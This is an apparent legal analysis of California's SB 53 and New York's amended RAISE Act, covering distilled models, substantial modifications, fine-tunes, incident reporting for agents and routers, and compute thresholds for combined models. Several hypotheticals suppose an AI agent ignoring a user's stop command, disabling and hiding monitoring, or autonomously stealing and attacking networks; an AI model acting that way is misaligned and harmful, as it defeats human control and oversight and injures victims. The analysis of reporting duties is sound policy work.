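Labenz expected distillation to be one of the bill's most contested provisions, but opponents paid it little attention. The Consumer Technology Association's *Memorandum in Opposition* (2025) criticised the definition of critical harm, the likely effect on open models and the outside audits that the bill then required, but did not mention distillation. A coalition of trade groups and policy organisations opposed the bill as a whole in a letter published by the R Street Institute as *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*.

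The AI Alliance (2025), an association representing open-source developers and researchers, came closest to making a specific objection. It warned that leading developers might restrict open releases because of obligations that applied when "they build AI derived from frontier models", and that start-ups would then lose free models they relied on. Its letter did not use the word distillation, but distilled models were the only derived models for which the bill had a separate rule.

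The concern was partly reasonable, because a laboratory that wanted to publish a small student model would have had to document its safety tests and withhold the model if the risk was unreasonable. But the laboratory already had those duties for the teacher model and could have reused much of that work. The clause also did not cover students that cost $5 million or less, or weaker ones.

### The 2026 replacement

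In December 2025, Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* cited two sources who had seen Governor Hochul's proposed changes. They said she wanted to replace the bill's whole text with SB 53's wording, with minimal changes. SB 53 has no distillation concept, as DLA Piper's (2025) comparison of the two laws noted, so the RAISE Act's distillation clause disappeared with the rest of the text. "They just let China off the hook," one of Lapowsky's sources said. Because of the $100 million test, however, the clause had placed little constraint on Chinese companies.

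The resulting bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the RAISE Act's article and added a new one with definitions close to California's. Its ten legislative findings do not mention distillation. Hochul's memo on signing the original act, as quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, lists standardized safety frameworks, 72-hour incident reports and a new office. The memo also covers incident reports about models modified by unaffiliated third parties, but it does not mention distilled models. Morrison Foerster's summary of the amendment lists three changes, to the revenue test, the penalties and the start date, and does not mention distillation either.

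New York most likely dropped distilled models because Hochul wanted the state's law to match California's, not because anyone decided against covering them in particular. The legislature kept only a few differences, such as the shorter reporting deadline. Lapowsky's sources said the rewrite went beyond what Tech:NYC, the state's technology lobby, had asked for, so it was not simply a list of industry demands. The distillation clause would also have been easy to give up because few if any existing models met it.

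In February 2026, while the legislature was considering the amendment to drop distilled models, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in a letter to federal lawmakers. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of campaigns to "illicitly extract Claude's capabilities", PBS News reports. The companies were objecting to the same practice that had worried Bores, but their complaint was that rivals were copying their work, while his concern was the copies' safety.

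The amendment also dropped the rule on sales of models. A frontier developer is now someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A bank that buys all the rights to a finished model therefore seems to have no duties under the law, unless it trains the model further or buys the company that made it.

The registration requirement retains a trace of the old rule. A large frontier developer must renew its disclosure statement whenever ownership of a frontier model changes. If one large laboratory sells a model to another, both are already registered. If the bank buys the model, the seller may have to report the sale, but the bank does not have to file anything.

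### Distilled models under the current laws

In both states, a distilled model is now covered only if it is itself a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not its teacher was a frontier model. At $1 per 10^18 operations, New York's 2025 floor of $5 million bought 5 × 10^24 operations, so the amendment removed coverage of distilled models trained with between 5 × 10^24 and 10^26 operations. Cheaper computing would have narrowed that range even without the amendment, since $5 million buys about 3 × 10^25 operations at 16 cents per 10^18.

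Both laws also require a report when a developer releases a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". It is hard to argue that this covers a laboratory's small student model when the student has its own weights, because the laboratory has trained a new model and left the large teacher unchanged. The argument is easier to make if the two share a brand name.

A student could still cross the threshold if some of the teacher's computing counted towards the student's total. The teacher's original training run is the hardest part to include, because the statutory count covers a model's original training and later modifications, and distillation does not modify the teacher. But if a developer makes the student by cutting parts out of the teacher and retraining what remains, the student is built from the teacher's weights. The teacher's whole training run then probably counts,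 as it would for a fine-tune.

It is less clear whether the computing that a teacher model uses to write training examples counts toward the total. The case against counting it is that writing an example does not train anything, and a developer could buy similar text from human writers. The statutory list also mentions training and modification but not the preparation of data. The case for counting it is that the list only sets out what the count "shall include", and the test is how much computing someone used to train the model. Reinforcement learning also involves generating text, and that computing is hard to separate from the training.

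A sensible rule would depend on when the teacher model runs. In some forms of distillation, it runs alongside the student and supplies probabilities for each next token, which the student learns to match. The teacher's computing is then part of the training run and should count. If the teacher generated a data set months earlier, perhaps for several students, its computing probably should not count.

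The choice makes little difference for a company collecting answers from a rival's model. A teacher with one trillion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^22 operations to generate 10 billion tokens, or 1/5,000 of the threshold. The company could also argue that this was not computing power "the person has used", because the rival's machines did the work. A fine-tuner could make the same argument about the training run it inherited.

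Whether the teacher's operations count could matter for a large laboratory. Suppose it trains a student with 50 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens, and runs the same teacher over all of them. Training the student takes 1.5 × 10^25 operations and running the teacher takes 10^26. The student is a frontier model only if the teacher's operations count, because its own training is 85 percent below the threshold.

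New York's new office could answer this by regulation, but it could not restore the 2025 clause, because the statute defines a frontier model by training compute and a regulation cannot change that definition. From January 2028, the office must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report that includes any changes it recommends to the act. Those changes could include covering distilled models again.

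### Summaries that still give the old definition

Many published guides to the RAISE Act still describe the distillation clause as law. Law firms wrote client alerts after Hochul signed the original text in December 2025. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), Kilpatrick Townsend's *From Transparency to Oversight* and a Jones Walker article, which the National Law Review also appears to carry, all include distillation in the definition of a frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine added an update to the top of its December alert but left the old definitions in the body. The alert also lists a yearly outside audit, which, according to MultiState, legislators had removed before the bill passed.

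*New York's RAISE Act* (Eden, 2026) combines the $500 million revenue test with the distillation clause, but neither the text the legislature passed in 2025 nor the one that replaced it contains both. Davis Wright Tremaine's later alert and Morrison Foerster's alert give the definitions that will apply from 1 January 2027.

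## What must a frontier developer do once its model is modified or built into a larger system?

A frontier developer must publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified version of its own model, but SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act largely let the developer decide which changes are substantial. The developer does not have to publish a new report when other people change the model, though it may have to notify the state if the changed model, or a product built on it, contributes to a catastrophe. The company that built the product usually has no duties, because both laws place them on whoever trained the frontier model.

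### The developer's own changes

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report gives basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, types of output and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card, the technical document that laboratories already publish with new models, can serve as the report. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* has the same rules on all these points.

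Neither law defines "substantially modified", but both require a large developer to explain in its published framework how it decides when a change is big enough to require a report. California's framework must describe how the developer "approaches" this decision, while New York's must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. A framework that satisfies California could therefore be too vague for New York, although Morrison Foerster called the two requirements identical.

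It is unclear whether a developer's own test for substantial modification is final. The California Legislature referred to how the developer "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough", which seems to leave the decision to the company. However, smaller frontier developers must also report substantial modifications even though they do not need a framework, so for them the phrase must have a meaning that does not depend on a company test. A court could hold large developers to that same meaning. A developer whose framework counted only changes that doubled a model's training compute would then risk violating the law, even if it applied its own test correctly.

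Once a large developer publishes a test for modifications, it must follow that test, which gives it a reason to keep the wording vague. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's allegation that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI denied it and said a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its safety framework. A developer with a vague test could defend itself in much the same way.

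A modified model that stays inside the company needs no transparency report, because "deploy" means making a model available to a third party. The definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so a laboratory can send a new version to an outside tester without publishing a report. Large developers must still send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The RAISE Act as passed was stricter because it counted a developer's own use as deployment. A laboratory would have needed a safety protocol before its staff used a new frontier model.

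### What Google, Meta and OpenAI count as substantial

The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a later version of a model as a substantial modification if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. Google checks for such changes after post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial run. It compares the new version with the last one it fully assessed, so a series of small improvements can add up to a substantial modification.

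The second condition excludes many changes. If a model became much better at translation or mathematics but was still far from the capabilities that worry Google, Google would not count the change as substantial. A risk-based test suits a law about catastrophic risk, but the basic transparency report also covers languages and types of output, which have little to do with catastrophes. If a new version could produce video for the first time, the old report would be out of date even if the model were no more dangerous.

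In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a team member at the research organisation GovAI welcomed the framework's clearer process for reassessing new versions, but found that as a whole it still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lists more triggers for a new report. Meta plans one when an update uses substantially more computing than the total used for the last version it reported on, when the model crosses one of Meta's risk thresholds, or when significant changes materially improve the model's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Those changes can include new tools or new scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it work as an agent. A model with lesser changes keeps the original model's risk rating.

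OpenAI identifies its *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), as its framework under California's law. The document has no separate test for "substantially modified". OpenAI commits to updating a model's report if something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the model's risks, but only for models subject to the EU's AI Act. Its examples include further training that changes the model's capabilities and integrations that make the model riskier.

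OpenAI could argue that the commitment covers any frontier model it also offers in Europe, and that it may run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model. That would still leave a gap for a model released only in the United States. SB 53 requires the framework to explain how the developer decides, so California's attorney general could reasonably argue that OpenAI's explanation is incomplete.

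The three frameworks would probably treat the same changes differently:

| Change by the developer | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training improves general performance, but the model stays far from dangerous capability levels | Not substantial | New report if the update took substantially more computing | No update |
| A new tool makes the model much better at cyberattacks, with no further training | Could be substantial, but the routine checks follow training | New report | Updated report, if EU law covers the model |
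| The developer publishes the weights of a model it had kept on its own servers | Not substantial | Updated report | Updated report if the risk is no longer acceptable, and EU law covers the model |

The laws themselves probably don't require a report when a developer publishes the weights of a model already in use (the last row), even though this lets outsiders retrain the model and remove its safeguards. Publishing the weights does not modify the model, and a model that customers have used for months is no longer new.

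### Is a stranger's fine-tune still the developer's model?

In both states, a developer deploys a frontier model by making it available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes publishing its weights or selling access over the internet. The developer must publish its report when it deploys the model. If someone else then fine-tunes a downloaded copy and posts the result, that person has deployed the modified version, so the original developer doesn't have to update its report. The person who fine-tuned the model must publish a report only if the fine-tuning made them a frontier developer, which will rarely happen if only their own computing counts.

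The definition of "deploy" also affects what a large developer must consider before release. The developer's framework must address catastrophic risk, which includes the foreseeable risk that deploying a model will materially contribute to mass harm. Deployment includes making the model available for modification, so a company that plans to publish weights should consider what foreseeable fine-tunes could do. The definition of catastrophic risk refers to harm from "a frontier model", not only from the version the developer released, and a general-purpose fine-tune of a frontier model is normally still a frontier model.

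A developer's duty to report incidents to the state is harder to apply, because it covers only incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", and neither law specifies whether a model fine-tuned by someone else still counts as the developer's. In California, the developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026) sets a deadline of 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

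SB 1047 was much clearer about derivatives than SB 53 is. It named them as a class and required a developer to report incidents only for those it controlled. SB 53 neither names derivatives as a class nor limits reporting to those the developer controls, so there are arguments on both sides about whether a developer must report incidents involving derivatives.

The argument against requiring the original developer to report is that a version fine-tuned by a third party is the third party's model. The legislature could have reused wording from Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, if it had wanted original developers to report on other people's versions.

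The argument for reporting rests on the word "pertaining". Even if the fine-tune is legally a separate model, an incident can pertain to the original model when most of the dangerous ability came from the original. The drafters also left out the reference to control, which would have spared developers from reporting on copies they could not reach. The legislature's findings describe incident reporting as a way to monitor a model's effects after deployment, and the original developer's knowledge would help with that.

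This second argument seems stronger when someone has only removed a model's safeguards than when they have retrained it extensively. New York's new office could settle the question for that state by regulation. Hochul's signing memo mentioned such incidents, but the amended text has no separate rule for them.

A downloaded copy with unmodified weights is the developer's model wherever it runs, so the developer must report a critical incident involving it. SB 53 is broader in this respect than SB 1047, which did not require reports on downloaded copies.

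### The power-grid attack under the current laws

In the earlier example, a stranger spends $2,000 removing an open-weight model's safeguards, then uses its instructions to attack California's power grid. Under SB 53, the developer would have nothing to report even if the fine-tune were still its model. The attack causes $800 million in damage, below the $1 billion threshold. The stranger also carries it out personally, and SB 53, unlike SB 1047, covers a cyberattack only if the model conducts it without meaningful human oversight. Under the current laws, a model's expert help counts only when it is for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

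Suppose instead that the modified model runs the attack by itself and causes $1.2 billion in damage. The developer must report the incident if it pertains to the developer's model, but not if the law treats the fine-tuned model as the stranger's alone.

Both states have another category that might apply: unauthorized access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury, even to one person. If the developer's licence lets people modify the model freely, a third party's change is authorized, but if the licence forbids removing safeguards, removing them is arguably unauthorized. A stricter licence could therefore give the developer more to report. The wording is not limited to break-ins to a developer's servers, though the drafters probably had those in mind.

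Neither law tells developers to look for incidents involving downloaded copies of their models, and each state's reporting deadline depends on what the developer knows. A developer might learn of an attack from the news. OpenAI says the ways it may detect an incident include the press and reviews of activity outside its own platform.

### When the model is only one part of a system

The current laws exclude harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". The exclusion adds little, because the main definition of catastrophic risk already requires the developer's own conduct, such as deploying the model, to contribute materially. It is more useful as confirmation that harm from a combined system can count when the frontier model did contribute, so a developer cannot avoid reporting a catastrophe just because another company built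 the product.

Neither law defines a material contribution. A model clearly makes one if it finds the security flaw used in an attack, but probably does not if it only corrects the spelling in the attacker's emails.

SB 1047 had a similar exclusion, which expressly treated other models as software. It applied unless the covered model had made a material contribution to "the other software's ability" to do the damage. The current laws do not mention other models, but this probably changes nothing because a model is normally considered software. The more important change is that the current laws consider whether the model materially contributed to the harm, not to the other software's ability. A model can contribute to a harm by choosing when and where to use a tool, without making the tool more capable.

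The RAISE Act as passed had no exclusion for combined software. Instead, under the New York State Senate's definition of a safety protocol, a large developer would have had to address the problem before release by describing how it tested whether its model could be modified, run with more computing or combined with other software in ways that increased the risk of critical harm. The Act's only comparable limit on responsibility applied when a person inflicted the harm. The developer's activities then had to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the person's conduct had to be a foreseeable and probable result of those activities and something the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated.

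Neither the amended act nor SB 53 requires such testing, but large developers have promised some of it in their frameworks. Google tries to use suitable scaffolding in its evaluations, so that it also assesses systems people are likely to build with the model. Meta evaluates a model together with the tools and scaffolding available in the planned release. These promises have some legal force because they are in the frameworks, though a company can weaken them if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

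### A coding agent built on a frontier model

Suppose a large frontier developer sells access to its model over the internet, and a start-up uses it to build a coding agent. The developer published its transparency report when it released the model. Nobody has to publish one for the agent or for a later version with better tools.

The start-up has no obligations under the frontier AI laws because, as Davis Wright Tremaine noted, building an application on someone else's model does not make it a frontier developer. This is true however dangerous the agent is and however much the start-up earns from it.

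Suppose the agent, working unsupervised, breaks into several banks and steals $1.3 billion. This is theft without meaningful human oversight, and the model clearly contributed, so the developer must report it in both states. The start-up may know about the theft first, but it has no duty to tell the state or the developer. It can report voluntarily, since both states must accept reports from the public. The developer could also use its contract to require notice from the start-up.

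A developer might also have to report a smaller incident, such as a single injury. If the agent ignores a user's command to stop working on a factory's software, and a machine then injures a worker, this could be a "loss of control" of a frontier model causing bodily injury. Neither law specifies whose control has to fail, but both mention the user's control in defining catastrophic risk, which supports counting a loss of the user's control here.

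The rule on deception is narrower. A developer must report a model that uses deceptive techniques against the developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The rule does not apply if the model disables the start-up's monitoring and hides this from the start-up, even though the start-up may be the only company watching what the agent does.

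If the developer had built the agent itself, it would have the same duty to report the theft. It would also have to decide whether the agent was a substantially modified version of its model. The natural answer is no because the weights are unchanged, but a framework like Meta's could still require a report.

### A router with one frontier model and two small ones

A company might save money by training two small models for easy requests and paying for access to a frontier model for hard ones. Ordinary software called a router sends each request to one of the models. The company is not a frontier developer, because none of the models it trained is above the threshold. The frontier model's developer has duties for its own model but not for the router or the small models.

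Suppose a user sets the system to work on a fraud, and it steals $2 billion without meaningful supervision. If the frontier model planned the fraud and the small models wrote to the victims, the frontier model contributed materially and its developer must report the incident. If the frontier model only summarised public news stories while the small models did the rest, the exclusion applies and nobody has to report the incident.

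The company that runs the router has the records that could show which of these happened. The frontier developer sees only the requests sent to its own model and may not be able to connect them to the fraud. Neither law requires the router company to keep its records or share them, so the developer might never discover an incident it would have had to report.

SB 53 also encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller foundation models. The New York State Legislature left that sentence out of its law. The encouragement would not apply to the router company, because the company is not a frontier developer.

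### An agent whose tools do the damage

A security company sells an agent that connects a frontier model to a ready-made program for breaking into networks, so that customers can test their own defences. A criminal buys the agent and gives it a list of companies to attack. The model issues the command that starts the program, and the program does everything else, causing $2 billion in damage.

The frontier developer probably has nothing to report, because a few lines of ordinary code could have started the program. It is also unclear whether the model engaged in a cyberattack or only passed on an instruction. The security company has no duties under either law, because it did not train a model. The victims could still sue it, since SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place.

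If the model chooses the targets itself and changes tactics when a defence blocks the program, it materially contributes to the harm, even though the program is what breaks in. The developer must then report the attack if nobody was meaningfully supervising the agent.

SB 1047's exclusion would probably have given the same answer in all but one of these cases:

| How the system caused the harm | Excluded under the current laws? | Excluded under SB 1047? |
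|---|---|---|
| The coding agent robs banks unsupervised | No | No |
| The router's frontier model plans a fraud that the small models carry out | No | No |
| The router's frontier model only summarises news | Yes | Yes |
| The model starts the attack program on the user's targets | Probably | Probably |
| The model chooses targets and tactics for the attack program | No | Arguably |

In the last row, the program could already break into networks, so on a literal reading the model added nothing to the program's ability. The attorney general could have argued that the ability to cause this harm included finding the right targets. The current wording avoids that dispute.

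Accidents can also fall outside the two current laws because both cover a model's unsupervised conduct only if it is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. Suppose a chemical plant connects a frontier model to the program that operates its valves, and the model carelessly gives a command that releases a toxic gas and kills 60 people. The model contributed materially to the deaths, but carelessness usually isn't one of those crimes. SB 1047 covered a wider range of crimes, including those based on recklessness or gross negligence. Under the current laws, the developer would have to report the accident only if it involved a loss of control, for instance if the model kept the valves open after the operators told it to stop.

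### When the company assembling the system also trains frontier models

A company that builds a system around another developer's model is sometimes a frontier developer itself, because it trained a different model. For example, a cloud provider might train its own frontier models and also offer customers a rival's new model on the day it is released. A literal reading would require the provider to produce its own transparency report for the rival's model, because the duty applies when "a frontier developer" deploys "a new frontier model", without specifying that the model must be the developer's own.

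The rest of the law supports the opposite reading. A large developer's report must summarise risk assessments made under its own framework, which applies only to its own frontier models. The duty to report incidents is also limited to "its frontier models". The better reading is that the rival reports on its own model, and the cloud provider reports only on models it trained.

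## Can a system built only from models below the threshold be covered?

A product built only from models below the threshold is almost certainly outside all of these laws, whatever the total computing used to train those models. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act define an AI model as a kind of "system", which leaves some room to argue otherwise. But both regulate a model only if someone used more than 10^26 operations to train it, and connecting finished models with software is not training. The answer can change if a developer merges the models' weights or trains the models together.

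Suppose a company trains three models separately, using 6 × 10^25 operations for each. One plans and writes, another specializes in code, and the third reads images and documents. The company connects them to a search tool and a program that runs code, adds a program that passes work between the models, and sells the result as a research assistant. Training took 1.8 × 10^26 operations in total, nearly twice the threshold, but each model is 40 percent below it. No component is a frontier model, so the laws can apply only if the whole product counts as a frontier model.

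### The case for treating the product as one model

SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), has the same definition. The research assistant easily fits it because it is an engineered system that works with some autonomy and affects a virtual environment whenever it runs code. It arguably fits better than a language model alone, which only produces text.

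The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for models and systems, and its definition of a *system* is very similar to California's definition of a "model". The EU definition, quoted in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025), has the same elements of autonomy, objectives, inference and influence on physical or virtual environments. California's attorney general could argue that the legislature deliberately gave the word "model" a definition broad enough to cover complete products.

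The product must also be a foundation model. The company trained the parts on broad data and designed the product for general output and many tasks. If the product is one model, the computing used to train it is arguably the 1.8 × 10^26 operations that went into its parts. The company did all of that training itself, so it would be a frontier developer whether or not inherited computing counts.

Both laws' singular references to "the original training run" and "a preceding foundation model" are a weaker objection to covering a combined system than they seem. SB 53's main provisions are in California's Business and Professions Code, which has a general rule that the singular includes the plural (Counsel Stack's *California § 16* (2026)). New York has the same rule for its statutes, according to the New York State Senate's *Number, singular and plural* (2014).

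The attorney general could also make the argument without relying on the word "system", by treating the planning model as the "preceding foundation model" and its connection to the other two as a "material modification". The count must include computing for material modifications, which on this theory means the 1.2 × 10^26 operations used to train the other two models, because the modification would have been impossible without those models.

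Courts are to interpret SB 53 liberally, and one of its purposes is to alert the public to serious risks. This also supports covering the research assistant, which is as dangerous as a frontier model if it can do the same things.

### The case against

The company trained three models and then wrote a program to connect them. It never trained the product as a whole, and the program adds nothing to the count toward the threshold. If the company had abandoned the product after finishing the third model, it would have done the same training and had three models below the threshold.

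The rule on singular and plural allows a court to read "run" as "runs", which makes sense for a developer that trains one model in several stages. But the runs must still be for the same model, so the rule removes an objection to counting the product as one model without providing a reason to do so.

The argument from "material modifications" is clever but strained. Connecting the planning model to the others takes almost no computing, and the company trained the others as separate models. The phrase also comes at the end of a list, after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which both change a model's weights. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as limited to things like the ones before it.

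Both laws also treat a model as separate from the software around it when they refer to its "combination with other software". In the research assistant, the search tool and the controlling program look like that other software. The attorney general could reply that "other software" means only software outside the product, but then what counts as part of the model would depend on what the seller packaged with it.

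That reading would also have odd results. A laboratory that added a calculator to its chatbot would arguably have created a different model. A cloud company that offered thirty small models through one interface might unintentionally have a frontier model. A developer starting to train a small model could not know whether it would later combine that model with others and pass the threshold.

When California's Department of Technology recommends new definitions under SB 53, it should aim for ones that let developers find out before training whether the law will apply to them, that are simple to use, and that outsiders can verify. Adding up the training compute of all the models in a product would satisfy all three criteria poorly. The criteria do not bind a court interpreting the present definition, but they suggest what the legislature wanted from a threshold.

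The resemblance to the EU's definition of a system is weak evidence too, because drafters have often been careless about the difference between models and systems. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, but only 43 for models. Most of the regulatory and standards definitions derived from OECD documents and kept their ambiguities. The paper proposes that a model should mean the trained parameters and their architecture, and a system should mean a model plus other components, such as an interface. Under those definitions, the research assistant is a system containing three models.

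The instruction to interpret SB 53 liberally adds little. In *Liberally Construing California Statutes*, Micheli (2022) counted more than 250 statutes with such wording. A California appeals court wrote in *People v. Eckard* (2011) that "liberal interpretation may not accomplish an end outside the terms of the statute", as quoted in a later case excerpted by the legal research company Alexi. In *Earl Ranch, Ltd. v. Industrial Accident Commission* (1935), the Supreme Court of California called it "futile and dangerous" to tamper with a statute's unmistakable language. SB 53's definition of a model is less clear than that, so *Eckard* is more useful here than *Earl Ranch*.

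The case against coverage is much stronger. A court that accepted the research assistant as a "system", and therefore as an AI model, would still have to find that someone had trained it as one. The argument for coverage is strongest where it appeals to purpose, but California's legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier might become dangerous and left them for later legislation.

New York's attorney general would have a harder time than California's arguing that such a system is covered. The amended RAISE Act has no instruction to interpret it liberally, and a separate clause limits the act to "frontier models". The state's new AI office could use its power to write rules to try to define a combined product as a model, but a developer could challenge the rule on the ground that nobody had trained the combination.

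Coverage is even less likely if the company downloaded the three models, because it would have done no training. In New York, three developers that planned the product together might count as one person, but that person would still have trained three models.

### The same product under SB 1047 and the 2025 RAISE Act

SB 1047 offered less support for the argument from the word "system". It used the same phrase, "engineered or machine-based system", to define "artificial intelligence" and left "artificial intelligence model" undefined. Its exclusion for combined harms referred to "other software, including other models", so its drafters evidently thought of a model combined with other models as several models.

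The research assistant was not a derivative either, because none of its three models was a copy of a covered model. At the earlier price of $1 per 10^18 operations, each model cost $60 million to train, so each was below the $100 million cost threshold as well as the compute threshold.

The wording of the RAISE Act as passed best supported the argument that such a system is covered. The act defined an AI model as "an information system or component of an information system" that uses AI techniques to produce outputs, and the research assistant is clearly an information system. But the act's $100 million cost test was based on the final training run, which cost only $60 million for each model. The attorney general would have had to add the three final runs together and again explain how three models were one.

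| Text | Best support for coverage | Main obstacle | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | An instruction to interpret the bill liberally | Each model is below both tests, and none is a copy of a covered model | Not covered |
| SB 53 | A model is a "system"; liberal interpretation | Nobody trained the product as one model | Not covered |
| RAISE Act as passed | A model can be an "information system" | Nobody trained the product as one model, and each final run cost $60 million | Not covered |
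| RAISE Act as amended | A model is a "system" | Nobody trained the product as one model | Not covered |

### When several models become one

Developers can also combine models by changing their weights, and then the current laws are more likely to apply.

**Averaging fine-tunes.** Suppose a company trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations and makes four fine-tunes of it, using 10^25 operations for each. Each fine-tune totals 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. The company then averages the four, weight by weight. Averaging often works for fine-tunes of the same base model because their weights still correspond to one another. It usually produces nonsense for models trained separately from scratch.

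The result is one model, with a single set of weights the same size as the base. The base run and each fine-tune should count once, which gives 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Adding the four totals would count the base run four times and give 3.6 × 10^26.

The better reading is that the company has made a frontier model, although it could object that averaging, like connecting models with software, is not training. The averaging takes only about 4 × 10^12 operations for a model with a trillion weights, but every weight in the new model comes from the base run and all four fine-tunes, and averaging is a material modification of the weights themselves. Because the company did all the computing, it is also a frontier developer.

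If a hobbyist instead averages four strangers' fine-tunes of another company's model, the result contains the same amount of training, but the hobbyist is a frontier developer only if inherited computing counts. A very literal court might also leave out the fine-tuning, because the count refers to modifications "the developer applies" and the hobbyist did none of it. The total would then be just over 8 × 10^25, too little for a frontier model.

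The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to apply the EU AI Act's own compute threshold. When a developer merges or averages weights, or starts a new model from existing weights, the new model's total includes the compute used to train those weights. Neither state's law has a comparable rule, and the guidelines do not bind American courts.

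**Joining models into one network.** A developer can also combine finished models into a larger network, add a small component that mixes their outputs at each step, and train everything together. Suppose it does this with three open-weight models, each trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, and uses another 2 × 10^25 for the joint training. The result is one model with one set of jointly trained weights.

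Whether the network is a frontier model depends on the rule on singular and plural. If "a preceding foundation model" can mean three models, the total is 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold. If it can mean only one, the total is 8 × 10^25 and the network is not a frontier model. The plural reading is better because someone has trained the combination as a model, and the combination keeps the results of all three original runs. But the developer's own share is only 2 × 10^25, so the developer has no duties unless inherited computing counts toward that share or it trained the three original models itself.

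The answer is less clear if the developer freezes the three models and trains only the component that mixes them, which might take 10^21 operations. A court could reasonably call the resulting network one model, because it produces a single prediction from all three models and the developer trained part of it for that purpose. The court could also decide that so little training left three models with a connector between them.

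**Training separate models as a team.** Suppose the research assistant's developer uses reinforcement learning to improve the whole product. A grader scores the finished answer, and the software adjusts the weights of all three models based on the score. The joint training takes 3 × 10^25 operations, divided equally among the models.

The developer now has a weaker argument that nobody trained the product. If the product counts as one model, its training used 2.1 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold. If it counts as three, each used 7 × 10^25, which is below it. The models still have separate weights, and the developer could sell or replace any of them alone, which favours counting three. But the argument from the word "system" is strongest here, because the developer trained the system as a whole.

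**Selling a router under one name.** A company might instead put its three models behind a router and sell them at one price as its "new model". They would still be three models, each below the threshold, because the name does not change how the company trained them. If the company claimed that its new model took 1.8 × 10^26 operations to train, the attorney general could use that statement against it, but the company could show from its records that no single model used close to that much.

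Many large models contain their own router. In a design called mixture of experts, the network uses only some of its internal parts for each token. The developer normally trains those parts and the router together, so they are one model and all the training counts toward the threshold. Such a model may look the same from the outside as a system that routes between separate models, but the two differ legally because of how they were trained.

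| Combination | Is there one model? | Total computing | Whose computing is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models connected by ordinary software | No | 6 × 10^25 each | The company's |
| Average of one company's four fine-tunes | Yes | 1.2 × 10^26 | The company's |
| Average of four strangers' fine-tunes | Yes | 1.2 × 10^26, or just over 8 × 10^25 on a literal reading | Almost all other people's |
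| Three open models joined and trained further | Yes | 2 × 10^26, or 8 × 10^25 if only one predecessor counts | 2 × 10^25 by the company, the rest by others |
| Three models trained as a team | Arguable | 2.1 × 10^26 as one, or 7 × 10^25 each | The company's |
| Three models behind a router with one name | No | 6 × 10^25 each | The company's |

### Computing spent when a model is used

The thresholds in all of these laws count the computing used to train a model, not the computing a developer or customer uses to run the finished model. This matters for composite systems because a product can often get better results by running its models for longer, making many attempts at a problem and keeping the best one.

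A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^18 operations to generate 10 million tokens while working on one hard problem. A hundred million such problems would take 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold, without bringing the model any closer to being a frontier model.

The RAISE Act as passed required large developers to describe how they tested the effect of running a model with more computing power. This duty applied only to frontier models, so it would not have covered the research assistant either.

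Running a model can still contribute to the training count if its output becomes training data. Suppose the company spends 5 × 10^25 operations having the research assistant solve problems, then trains the planning model on the best solutions with another 10^24. If only the training counts, the planning model's total is 6.1 × 10^25. If the computing used to produce the solutions counts too, the total is 1.11 × 10^26 and the planning model is a frontier model.

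The state laws do not settle whether that computing counts, just as they do not settle it for a teacher model's examples in distillation. The European Commission counts it if the data is not publicly accessible, and includes the computing used for discarded attempts. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computing for all 100 counts. But the computing used to train a teacher model does not, so even under the EU's rule, the computing used to train the other two models would not count toward the planning model's total.

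### The provisions that reach smaller models

SB 53's whistleblower protections are broader than the rest of the act. They are in a separate chapter of California's Labor Code, which defines catastrophic risk and critical safety incident in terms of foundation models instead of frontier models. An employee can therefore warn the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. Under this chapter, a theft of weights can also be a critical safety incident if it leads only to property damage, whereas the main reporting rules require a death or an injury.

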